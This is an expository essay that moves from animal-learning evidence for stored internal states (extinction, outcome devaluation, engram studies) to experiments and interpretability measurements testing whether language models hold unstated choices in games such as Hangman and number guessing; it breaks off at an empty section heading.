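In extinction, a learned response declines when the outcome that supported it stops. For example, a rat that has learned to fear a tone followed by a shock will gradually stop freezing if the tone keeps coming without the shock. One explanation is that the rat has unlearned the connection.

Three kinds of experiment count against this. Fear often returns after a long delay, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. It can also return after a reminder, such as a shock without the tone, or after a change of place. Bouton and King (1983), in *Contextual Control of the Extinction of Conditioned Fear*, taught rats to fear a tone in one box, then extinguished the fear in either the same box or a different one. When they tested all the rats in the original box, fear returned in those that had gone through extinction in the different box.

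Nakajima, Urushihara and Masaki (2002) found the same pattern in lever pressing. They rewarded rats for pressing in one place and then trained them to stop by omission, which means giving food only if the rat does not press. Rats that learned to stop in a second place pressed more when they returned to the first, but rats that spent the same number of sessions in one place did not.

The argument is that the animal could not have relearned the response, because it had only waited, changed location or received a shock without the tone. If the response returns, extinction can't have erased everything that supported it. The animal must have kept the original learning and acquired something else that suppresses the response.

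A rival explanation is that time or the reminder makes the animal more fearful in general. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analyses an experiment by Gershman and colleagues that helps to address this. Rats heard a tone with a shock three times, and 24 hours later they heard the tone 24 times. One group received no shocks during those 24 trials (standard extinction). A second group received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so they became less frequent (gradual extinction). A third group received the same number of shocks as the second, but they became more frequent.

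The experimenters tested some of the rats after another 24 hours and again 30 days later. They gave others two shocks without the tone and tested them a day afterwards. Fear returned less after gradual extinction than after either of the other procedures. In each comparison, all the groups had waited equally long or received the same shocks, so general fearfulness can't explain the difference.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the rat guesses which unseen cause is producing its present experiences. It learns how strongly each cause predicts a shock by the rule

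ΔV = η(x − V)

Here V is the strength of the prediction, x is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. With their settings (V starts at 0.05, and η is 0.4 for a shock and 0.2 for its absence), three shocks raise V to about 0.79. If the next 24 trials, all without a shock, updated the same V, it would fall to about 0.004, and almost no fear would be left to return. But when the shocks stop abruptly, the rat infers a second, safe cause, and V for the dangerous cause stays at about 0.79. After a month both causes are about equally likely to be active again, so fear returns. When the shocks fade out gradually, the rat attributes all the trials to one cause and unlearns the danger.

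The model needed several extra assumptions to fit the results, and it matches the order of the groups but not their exact freezing rates. Song and colleagues also say that the original findings may need further testing. The evidence that a trace survives is stronger than the evidence for their account of how the rat keeps it, because many experiments besides Gershman's have found that extinguished fear returns.

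### Food that has lost its value

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so out of habit or because it wants the food. To tell these apart, experimenters use a method called outcome devaluation, in which they make the food less attractive after training and then measure whether the rat still presses the lever.

In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. The experimental rats then learned an aversion to the food they had worked for, while the control rats learned an aversion to the free food. Rats typically learn such an aversion by becoming ill after eating the food. In a later test where the lever produced nothing, the experimental rats pressed less than the control rats.

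During the test, pressing the lever never gave a rat the food it now disliked, so a bad result can't have discouraged the pressing. A pure habit would also have been unaffected, because pressing had always led to something good. The rats must have learned separately that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad, then combined the two. The hidden state therefore includes some record of the outcome.

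The control group addresses the most obvious objection, which is that illness makes rats less active or puts them off the test chamber. The control rats had also acquired an aversion to a food they had eaten during the experiment. Adams and Dickinson confirmed in a later test that the two aversions were about equally strong.

A harder explanation to rule out is that the lever had become a sign of the food, so a rat with an aversion to the food stayed away from the lever. Dickinson, Campos and colleagues addressed this in *Bidirectional Instrumental Conditioning* (1996) by training rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When they devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had produced it, whereas avoiding the pole would have reduced pushes in both directions.

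However, Adams found in 1982 that after much longer training, rats kept pressing the lever for a food they no longer wanted. Dickinson and Balleine later proposed that an animal learns a food's new value mainly by eating it in the new condition. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore have formed a habit, or it may not yet have learned the food's new value.

### One thirst behind many measures

Unlike a memory of a maze, thirst changes from hour to hour and can arise in several ways. In *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts* (1959), Neal Miller asked when psychologists are justified in treating thirst as one variable. He paired three causes of thirst (hours without water, a diet of dry food and an injection of salt solution) with three measures: how fast a rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine must be added to the water to stop it drinking.

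If each of three causes acts separately on each of three measures, a theorist has nine relations to describe, but only six if all the causes change one variable that affects all the measures. With two causes and two measures, there are four relations either way.

We can also derive a prediction from a single variable that doesn't follow from nine separate relations. Suppose a day without water and a certain dose of salt lead rats to drink the same amount. If both act only through thirst, and drinking always increases with thirst, they must have produced the same thirst, so they should also produce the same rate of pressing and the same tolerance for quinine. The argument for one state is strong when many such predictions come true and weak when researchers have measured only drinking.

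Miller, Sampliner and Woodrow (1957) compared water that thirsty rats drank with water delivered straight into the stomach. Drinking the water reduced both later drinking and bar pressing more than stomach delivery did, so the two measures agreed. Miller also found a case in which measures of hunger disagreed. Some rats with damage to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, ate more than normal rats when food was freely available but worked less for it. Anyone who measured only eating would have called them hungrier. No single variable that raises both eating and work can explain this result.

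Several measures can also change together because of a more general state, such as excitement or illness. Miller's quinine test helps distinguish thirst from illness, because sickness from a salt injection should make a rat give up on bitter water sooner, while thirst should make it persist. Experimenters can also track a measure that thirst should not raise, such as how often the animal presses for dry food. If this rises too, the animal may only be more active.

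### Summaries and claims about things

The word "thirst" can summarise Miller's results, or it can name something in the rat. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished intervening variables, which only summarise relations among observations, from hypothetical constructs, which are things or processes that someone claims exist. In their examples from physics, the resistance of a wire summarises how much current flows at a given voltage, while an electron is supposed to be an entity, and statements about it mean more than any list of meter readings.

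They gave three tests for an intervening variable. Its statement uses only words that the theorist can reduce to observations. It is correct if and only if the laws it summarises are correct. Its value comes directly from grouping the terms in those laws. A hypothetical construct fails all three tests because it has what they call "surplus meaning": the observations can match a theory's predictions exactly even if the thing the construct refers to doesn't exist.

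Hull's habit strength was one of their examples. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how Hull wanted to tie such variables precisely to observable events, so that psychology could stand beside the physical sciences. His equation was

H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t its delay, t′ the time between the stimulus and the response, and N the number of rewarded trials. An experimenter can measure everything on the right except the constants M, i, j, k and u, which come from fitting the data. H is therefore a name for a convenient group of terms, and MacCorquodale and Meehl note that other groupings would give 15 equivalent sets of variables. If Hull added that H is a change in the rat's nerves, that claim could be false even if the equation fitted perfectly.

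A summary can still be wrong if the measures it combines disagree. Physicists can measure an electric current by how much silver it deposits or how far it deflects a needle, and only experiment can show that the two methods agree. Miller's three measures of thirst need to be tested in the same way, as his hungry-looking rats with brain damage showed.

*An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding* (Roitblat, 2024) applies the distinction to claims about language models. If "reasoning" just means good scores on reasoning tests, it can't explain those scores, just as resistance can't explain the voltage drop that defines it.

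MacCorquodale and Meehl called the word "state" wholly non-committal, since it specifies only that the conditions are internal. The s in p(y | x, s) is equally non-committal, and behaviour alone can justify it. A claim about what carries the state goes further, and they argued that such claims must also fit the findings of more basic sciences. Psychoanalytic descriptions of libido as something that flows and gets dammed up fail this requirement, because the nervous system has no pipes through which it could flow.

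### The search for a physical trace

Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" in 1904 for the physical trace of a memory. Karl Lashley spent decades looking for such traces and described the results in *In Search of the Engram* (1950). He taught rats a maze, removed part of their cortex (the outer layer of the brain), and tested them again. They made more errors the more cortex he had removed, but which part he removed mattered little.

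The memory might therefore be spread across the cortex. Another possible explanation is that a rat can find its way by sight, touch and smell, and a small injury may leave enough of these senses for it to manage. Failure after any surgery is also ambiguous, because the animal may have lost either the memory or the ability to use it.

Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993), in *Localization of a Memory Trace in the Mammalian Brain*, separated these possibilities in rabbits, which learn to blink at a tone if a puff of air to the eye always follows it. A drug temporarily silenced a small part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, during training. The rabbits didn't blink at the tone, and once the drug wore off they had to learn from the beginning. Other rabbits received the drug in the red nucleus, which relays the cerebellum's signals towards the muscles. They didn't blink at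 the tone during training either, but they did once the drug wore off, without further training. They had learned while the route to the muscles was blocked, so the memory trace could not have depended on activity in the red nucleus.

Josselyn, Köhler and Frankland (2015), in *Finding the Engram*, proposed four criteria for a memory trace. It is a lasting change produced by a particular experience, its content reflects that experience, a suitable cue can make it affect behaviour again, and it lies dormant between uses. Its dormancy distinguishes it from the activity that occurs during recall. Experimenters test for a trace by observing the cells involved, removing or silencing them, and activating them artificially.

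In *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (2009), Han, Kushner and colleagues taught mice to fear a tone, then killed a group of cells in the amygdala, a region important for fear. They chose cells that their earlier work had linked to the memory. The mice lost the fear, but killing a similar number of cells at random did not have this effect. The mice could still learn a new fear, so they had not lost the ability to be afraid.

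Researchers can also activate the cells thought to hold a memory. In *Optogenetic Stimulation of a Hippocampal Engram Activates Fear Memory Recall* (2012), Liu, Ramirez and colleagues marked cells in the hippocampus that were active while mice received shocks in one box. The mice froze when light switched these cells on in a different box. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), the same group marked the cells active in a harmless box and switched them on while the mice received shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless box, where they had never been shocked.

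Silencing the cells shows that recall depends on them, and activation shows that they can trigger recall in an otherwise intact brain. Neither test shows that these cells contain the whole memory, because their activity spreads to many others. The tests still make the engram more than an intervening variable, because experimenters can now change the proposed trace directly and predict what the animal will do.

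### What the designs take for granted

The five behavioural designs share four assumptions, which are so natural for a rat that experimenters seldom mention them.

1. **There is one continuous subject.** The rat that freezes on day 30 is the rat that heard the tone on day 1. If someone had exchanged it for another, the test would reveal nothing about what the first one had kept.

2. **The body carries the state between sessions.** A rat goes back to its cage after each run, and its brain, blood and stomach go with it. The surroundings can also carry a trace, as when a slime mould avoids the trail it has left. Duvelle and Grieves point out that rats in one early maze could have followed the scent of those that ran before them. An experimenter who wants to study the animal's memory has to clean or change the maze.

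3. **Time passes for the subject.** A rat gets thirsty while it sits in its cage, and extinguished fear can return during a month in which nothing relevant happens. The delay is part of the treatment, even if the experimenter does nothing.

4. **Nobody can rewind or copy the subject.** One rat can't both have and not have the earlier runs through the maze, so experimenters compare groups and rely on random assignment to make them alike. The result describes the groups, and may not hold for every rat in them. Testing also changes the animal. Each press in Adams and Dickinson's test taught the rat that the lever no longer produced food, so a second test would have measured a rat with a different history.

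## Tests of whether a model can hold an unwritten choice

A researcher can rerun a conversation with a language model or branch it partway through. Two research groups have done this to test whether a model that says it has thought of something has actually chosen anything.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) used the game of 20 questions to pose the problem. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and answers every question about that object. According to the paper, when a chatbot plays, every object that fits its answers so far remains possible, and it settles on one only when it has to name it. On this view, the chatbot lacks a commitment, meaning an option that a model selects before stating it and that its later answers depend on.

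### Yes answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used very short conversations to test whether models commit to a number they haven't stated. Each conversation contained a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, an acknowledgement that the model had done so, and one question, such as whether the number was 4. They ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers. They tested 17 models, dated from May 2024 to April 2025.

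If a model chooses its number before the question arrives and answers truthfully, it says yes to a number exactly when it has chosen that number. The probability of a yes to 4 is then the probability that it chose 4, and so on for the others. Since it must have chosen one of the ten,

P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | 10) = 1

The rule allows a player to favour some numbers. For example, a player who chooses 7 half the time and 3 the other half has a probability of 0.5 for each of those numbers and zero for the other eight.

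Seven of the models never answered yes for any number, so their sum was 0. Four more had sums within 0.05 of zero. One of them, o1-mini, has a published sum of −0.005, which must be an error because frequencies can't be negative. Three had sums between 0.2 and 0.65, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 0.640. Only three had sums near or above 1: Llama-3.1-8B with 0.980, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama-3.1-405B with 1.195.

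Huang and colleagues suggest that most models judged each guess by how likely it was to be right. A guess among ten numbers is usually wrong, so "no" is the more likely answer each time. They acknowledge that a low sum could also come from a model that had chosen a number and answered falsely.

### A sum of one without a choice

GPT-4o's sum of 1.085 is close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, but this isn't good evidence that the model had chosen a number. A model that says yes to any number with probability 0.1, whatever it said before, also has a sum of 10 × 0.1 = 1. So does a model that picks a new number after each question and answers truthfully about that one.

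The difference would show if the researcher asked about all ten numbers in one conversation. A player with a number in mind says yes exactly once. Ten independent answers, each with a 0.1 chance of yes, produce exactly one yes in about 39% of conversations, none in 35%, and two or more in 26%.

GPT-4o's results for other ranges also suggest that its sum was a coincidence. Someone holding a number in mind would have a sum of 1 for every range, but GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. For the numbers 1 and 2, it never said yes to either.

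The spread of its answers supports the same conclusion. With ten numbers, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of the conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Huang and colleagues give a single wording for the acknowledgement, so they probably supplied it instead of letting each model write its own. If so, the text before the question was identical in every conversation, and any number the model had settled on would have been identical too. It should have said yes to that number almost every time and to the others almost never. The 60.5% rate suggests that the randomness arose when the model sampled its answer.

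People asked for a number between 1 and 10 also favour 7. Huang and colleagues propose their sum as a way to tell machines from humans, but they report no human results. A commenter on *There is no one there*, a forum post about an informal version of the test, objects that people may also forget their number as they answer more questions.

### Up to 250 questions about one object

In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked a model to choose an object privately and then compare it with other objects. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness, in random order. The game ended when no object could fit all the answers, for example if the model had said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. If the model never contradicted itself, the game stopped after 250 questions.

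GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models not having chosen an object. A player with an object in mind only has to check each question against that object, however long the game has lasted, while a player without one has to make each answer consistent with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as they accumulate.

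In a test of the explanation, GPT-4o was given the missing information. In some games it was told the object at every step, in others it was given the correct rankings for each attribute, and in others it was given both.

| What GPT-4o received | Games without a contradiction | Average questions before a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 13.5% | 75 |
| The rankings | 3.0% | 55 |
| The object | 21.0% | 68 |
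| The object and the rankings | 27.5% | 88 |

They conclude from these results that holding the choice internally is the "primary bottleneck", but the results count against this. When GPT-4o could read the name of the object at every step, and so had no need to hold a choice, the share of games in which it contradicted itself fell only from 86.5% to 79%. If the missing choice had been the main cause, supplying it should have removed most of the failures.

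The comparison that best supports their claim is between the two conditions with rankings, where naming the object raised the success rate from 3.0% to 27.5%. So the choice seems to matter. But adding the rankings had lowered performance, and with both kinds of help the model still failed in nearly three quarters of the games.

Some of the remaining failures probably occur because the comparisons are hard to judge. When GPT-4o was given the object, density and hardness accounted for 90 of its 158 failures, compared with 53 of 173 when it received nothing extra. It's not obvious whether a bicycle is harder than a brick, and a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question will contradict itself even when it has been told the object is a bicycle. The rankings may not have helped much here, because each of the 60 objects appears in only one of them; a car, for example, is ranked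 by volume but not by hardness.

Small error rates also add up over a long game. If a contradiction were equally likely at every question, a rate of about one in 190 would leave only 27.5% of games without a contradiction after 250 questions. A useful control would be to name the object and ask each question in a fresh conversation. Wrong or unstable answers there would mean the model judges the objects poorly, and any extra contradictions in the long game would come from its length.

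Success in such a game doesn't prove that the model committed to a choice either, as Huang and colleagues accept. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) describes a similar test in which a model must pick a secret word from a fixed list and loses at its first contradiction. The scripted questioner sometimes asks something whose answer already follows from earlier replies, to check whether the model contradicts itself. This exposes a model that answers carelessly, but not one that never chose a word and works out each reply from the words that still fit.

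### A magician's routine

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, the user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat them in the same order, and then rearrange them, all without writing any down. If the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 1, the sequence starts as 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1, and moving the first number to the end gives 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 3. The model then moves the first three numbers somewhere into the middle, which leaves a 3 at each end. It sets aside the 3 at the front, and the remaining steps remove everything except the 3 at the back. Whatever the four numbers were, the last one left should match the one set aside.

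Without written reasoning, most of the models gave matching numbers in fewer than 6% of 150 trials. Llama-3.1-405B had the highest rate, at 26%. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 gave matching numbers in every trial and o3-mini in 96.7%.

A perfect score doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 had held four numbers since the first message. The model can reason after the final question, so it could have picked the numbers then and worked through the whole routine in writing. A model can also produce a match by giving the number it picks most often twice. About two thirds of o1-mini's correct answers were 7.

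### Forked games of Hangman and diagnosis

Baldelli and colleagues argued that a chatbot can't keep a secret outside the text it receives, and they tested this with forked conversations. In each game of Hangman, a scripted player asked the model to choose a secret word and then guessed letters. After four turns, the software copied the conversation. In one copy, the player asked the model to reveal its word. In each of five others, the player asked whether the secret was a particular word, and the model had to answer yes or no. One of the five words was the revealed word, and the other four also fit the letters and blanks on the board. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the other four.

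A second game imitated an exercise for medical students. The model played a patient with a hidden illness, the player asked about symptoms, and the candidates were illnesses that fitted the model's answers.

Baldelli and colleagues ran 50 games for each combination of method, model and task. They used two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from 2025. In plain chat, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every turn, while in a second condition it kept all of it in the context. In the most successful of their own designs, a separate call to the model after each reply rewrote a short private note, which the model could read on the next turn. The table gives the percentage of games passed.

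| Model | Hangman, plain chat | Hangman, reasoning kept | Hangman, notes | Diagnosis, plain chat | Diagnosis, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Models that failed at Hangman in plain chat did well once the software kept their private reasoning or a private note. The secret word was written in that private text, so these successes don't involve an unwritten choice. One saved note lists "planet" as the secret, along with the guessed letters and remaining lives.

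A model with no secret that guesses, saying yes to each candidate independently with probability p, passes with probability p(1 − p)⁴. This is highest when p is 0.2, at about 8%. With only 50 games per condition, the plain-chat Hangman scores of 2% to 12% are roughly what such a model would get.

Four memory systems that store and retrieve parts of the conversation didn't help, scoring 0% to 14% on Hangman. Example entries from these systems include the rules and the guessed letters but not the word, which had never been in the public text. Results were mixed when the model itself decided whether to update its notes. With the method that rewrites the whole note each time, Qwen3-32B passed 12% of Hangman games when it made that decision, compared with 92% when the software updated the note automatically.

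### How the games failed

Baldelli and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

- **Leakage:** the model named its secret before the player asked for it.
- **Over-confirmation:** it said yes to the revealed secret and to at least one other candidate.
- **State substitution:** it said no to the revealed secret and yes to another candidate.
- **All denial:** it said no to all five.

GPT-OSS-20B mostly answered no, much like the models that never answered yes in the number game. GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several words in Hangman but answered no to every illness in the diagnosis game. A model without a secret can therefore make opposite errors, depending on which answer seems more plausible in context.

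The turn at which the software copied the game made little difference. Baldelli and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on Hangman games copied after two, four, six and eight turns. The model passed 8% to 18% of the games in plain chat and 94% to 100% with its reasoning kept. In the main experiment, it had passed only 82% with its reasoning kept, so a gap of ten points between two conditions may mean very little.

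The diagnosis results are weaker even when the model has a written secret. Qwen3-32B passed only 16% of the time with its reasoning kept and 18% with notes. It often leaked the illness, which counts as a failure even if its later answers are consistent. Baldelli and colleagues attribute the leaks to training that rewards openness and helpfulness, but they didn't test this. Their instructions may have contributed, since they cast the model as both "the attending physician" and the patient, and a physician would normally name the illness.

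GPT-OSS-120B passed 54% of the diagnosis games with its reasoning kept and 96% with notes, so keeping a secret in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens, while the accumulated reasoning was about ten times as long. The model may sometimes have failed to find the illness in all that text, or found several it had considered.

### Newer models and kept reasoning

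Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and neither study seems to have been fully repeated on a model released in 2026. The most recent systems that Baldelli and colleagues tried were ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the informal trial on 25 November 2025 where Gemini's word changed from GALAXY to JUNGLE. All three systems at first responded as if they had a stored word, but when the researchers pressed them, they replied that they had none. These replies are weak evidence, because the researchers had invited that answer if the systems couldn't see the word in the conversation.

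Since then, some companies have started to let models keep their private reasoning between turns. *OpenAI's Reasoning models* guide, written for GPT-5.5, still describes what Baldelli and colleagues assumed, that the software discards reasoning between turns. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers a setting that gives the model its reasoning from earlier turns, and *OpenAI's Model guidance* lists the same feature for GPT-6. According to *Anthropic's Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and all Claude models numbered 4.6 or higher keep earlier reasoning in the context, while Sonnet 4.5 and earlier models did not. Alibaba Cloud offers the option for Qwen but leaves it off by default.

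A model that keeps its reasoning should play Hangman about as well as the models in the second condition did, provided that it wrote the word down in that reasoning. It may not have written it down, since Anthropic warns that its newer models can skip reasoning on easy requests, and GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning when it played Hangman in the November trial. The closest thing to a test on a 2026 model is an anecdote in Tokenfeed's *Qwen3.6 knows what it was thinking if you let it*. With the setting for keeping reasoning off, the model generated a second number in its reasoning and later insisted that there wasn't one.

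If the software keeps the model's reasoning, the user may be storing a secret they can't read. *Anthropic's Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks and send them back with each new message. According to the guide, adding new messages at the end of a conversation leaves the blocks valid, so researchers could fork a conversation there and the Hangman test would still work. Changing an earlier message invalidates the later blocks on Claude Fable 5.1 wherever the check applies, and the request fails unless the developer allows the software to drop them. A researcher who allowed this to compare two histories could accidentally remove the private reasoning and mistake the result for an effect of the changed message.

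### What agreement between copies can show

Copies of a game can agree just because the model has a strong favourite, as with the agent that always answers for "jazz". Suppose that, given a public transcript H, a model without private text would reveal the word w with probability p(w | H). Two copies then reveal the same word with probability

Σ p(w | H)²

where the sum runs over all possible words. If 20 words are equally likely, the copies agree 5% of the time. If the model says "planet" 90% of the time and ten other words 1% each, they agree 81% of the time. Baldelli and colleagues found strong favourites of this kind, including "sarcoidosis" for GPT-OSS-120B in the diagnosis game. That might be part of the reason why this model passed 26% of those games in plain chat. They also used a low sampling temperature, 0.3, which makes likely words even likelier.

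To account for some words being chosen more often than others, a researcher could collect many separate games with the same public transcript H and estimate p(w | H) from the words revealed. If copies of one game agree more often than the formula predicts, something other than the public text must have carried the word over from before the game was copied. In an ordinary transformer, that could only be private text or cache entries left over from it.

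This comparison can't detect a choice that follows entirely from the public text. A network might compute "planet" when it generates the claim that it has thought of a word, then reuse that result at every guess. Or it might recompute at each guess that "planet" is the most likely word. Only the first is a commitment, but both could produce identical replies.

Failing such a test doesn't prove that the network selected nothing. Huang and colleagues conclude that current models lack persistent internal states, but a model could have represented a word when it claimed to have one and then failed to use it when answering. A model's behaviour can show that its answers didn't follow from one fixed choice, but finding out whether a choice existed and had no effect requires measuring the activations when the model says it has thought of a word.

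## Measurements inside the network during a conversation

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation, and change any of them, while the model plays a guessing game. They can therefore look for a word that the model represented but never used.

### Reading, replacing and adding activations

Take the assistant that asks for confirmation after several database changes have failed, and suppose a researcher suspects that its activations contain a variable for the earlier failures. One way to look for it is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the residual vector h at a chosen layer and position. Most probes are linear:

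prediction = w·h + b

The values of w and b come from fitting the probe to conversations with and without failures. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about failures in a form that a simple calculation can extract. This doesn't show that the network uses that information. The error messages are in the context, so it would be surprising if the activations didn't reflect them at all.

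In activation patching, the researcher replaces activations in a run that had failures with activations from a run that had none, then lets the network finish. If the network then produces fewer requests for confirmation, something in the replaced activations was affecting its behaviour. But a whole residual vector also contains much that is unrelated to failures, so replacing only a small part of it is more informative.

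The researcher can also add a vector v that stands for a concept:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the addition. If adding v makes the assistant cautious in a conversation without failures, the network can respond to v. That doesn't prove that v caused the caution in ordinary runs, since a large α may produce activations that never occur naturally. To test that, the researcher has to remove v from runs where it occurs without being added. Neuroscientists face the same limits when they activate or silence the cells that may hold a mouse's memory.

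### Ten options and the word DONE

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether telling a model to choose something secretly produces a choice, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models with public weights. The prompt listed ten options, numbered 0 to 9, and told the model to choose one secretly and respond only with DONE. The test software, rather than the model, wrote DONE and the answers to the five yes-or-no questions that followed. At six points in this exchange, the software saved the computation, asked in a separate branch which option the model had chosen, and calculated the probability of each possible answer without sampling one.

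When the instruction was only to choose, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the system prompt added that the secret choice was index 8, that answer received about 99.9% of the probability. In a separate version that asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also sampled an option and put it into the conversation history. Later answers matched it in about 99% of the branches.

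In another condition, the prompt said that a different player had made the choice and that the model would relay that player's answers. This shows what the answers look like when the model has no choice of its own to report. A further condition mentioned that the model had chosen index 9 in a finished game, to check whether any number connected with choosing would shift the answers toward it. Shkolnikov reports that such distractors didn't change the overall result, but he gives no separate figures for either condition.

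A choice thus became readable once the text contained it, and it then controlled what the model reported. We don't know whether it would also have controlled the model's play, because the software scripted the answers during the game. Those answers also make the late measurements harder to interpret, since two of the five questions eliminated every option except index 8, and a model that named 8 at the end could have inferred it from the conversation.

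The method is a more precise version of the forked conversation, and it measures answer probabilities rather than activations. Shkolnikov infers that no choice differed between runs because they all contained the same tokens up to DONE. The network could still have made the same choice in every run. If it had settled on 7 and used it later, the answers would have clustered on 7, and they didn't. But if it had represented 7 and then did not use it, the answers would have been just as spread out.

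The experiment changes how to read an earlier result from Luo and colleagues, who asked models at successive turns which secret they had chosen and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there was no stated choice, with answers such as 3, then 7, then 1. The drift almost disappeared when the context stated the choice.

### Answers that settle before they appear

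In some tasks a model does favour one answer well before giving it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to write five lines, the last of which gave the verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

where S is the log-probability that the model would continue with that answer. A δ of 2 means that, of the two answers, yes has about 88% of the probability. They counted the model as committed from the first token where δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, provided that the other answer never took the lead afterwards.

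| Task | Runs | Average token at which the answer appeared | Average tokens between commitment and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | 43 | 17 |
| Same question, different prompt wording | 96 | 54 | 20 |
| Same question, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | 41 | 17 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 64 | 37 | 31 |

When the model compared two sums, its preference usually settled within the first few words of its reply. The model answered incorrectly in about 16% of those runs, and in eight of the incorrect runs it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens before stating it. So δ tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is correct.

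Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on one layer to predict δ. Its predictions had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with δ on the kind of prompt it was trained on. It did worse on another kind, which suggests that the network represents the preference differently in different contexts. Changing the activations directly shifted δ but did not reliably change the model's written answer, so the evidence that the altered representation controlled the answer is weak.

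This task also differs from a guessing game. The four numbers in the prompt determine whether their sum is even, so the model only has to work out the answer. In Hangman, nothing in the prompt favors "planet" over "jazz" as the secret word.

### Concepts held silently

Researchers at Anthropic found clearer evidence of control. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method they call the Jacobian lens, which links activations to words the model might produce. For each layer ℓ they calculated the matrix

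J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The matrix J(ℓ) describes how a small change to the residual vector at position t changes the last layer's vector at the same position or any later one, t′. It is an average over positions and a thousand prompts, so that it reflects what an activation generally does rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then by the model's output matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

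Each token has its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of the vectors formed by combining a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one experiment, the prompt told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" as the top word in several layers. When the prompt told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at the same place and "seven" appeared in later layers. The copied sentence contained no trace of either task. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Concepts the model was told to ignore appeared less often than those it was told to think about, but more often than those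 the prompt didn't mention.

To test whether such representations affect behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of the direction for soccer and 1 unit of the direction for rugby. The swap changes these to 1 unit for soccer and 5 for rugby, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

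That reading came immediately before the answer, so it might show only the next word. Another test involved a concept that the model never wrote. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the network changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the substitute's answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the two answers directly took effect in later layers than swapping the animals, so the network seems to have used the animal to find the number. This makes it less likely that the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8".

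The example closest to a secret choice involved a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight", and the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. This meets the definition of a commitment, but it's a single illustrated case, and the plan had to last for only a few words.

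### Representations that are present but not in use

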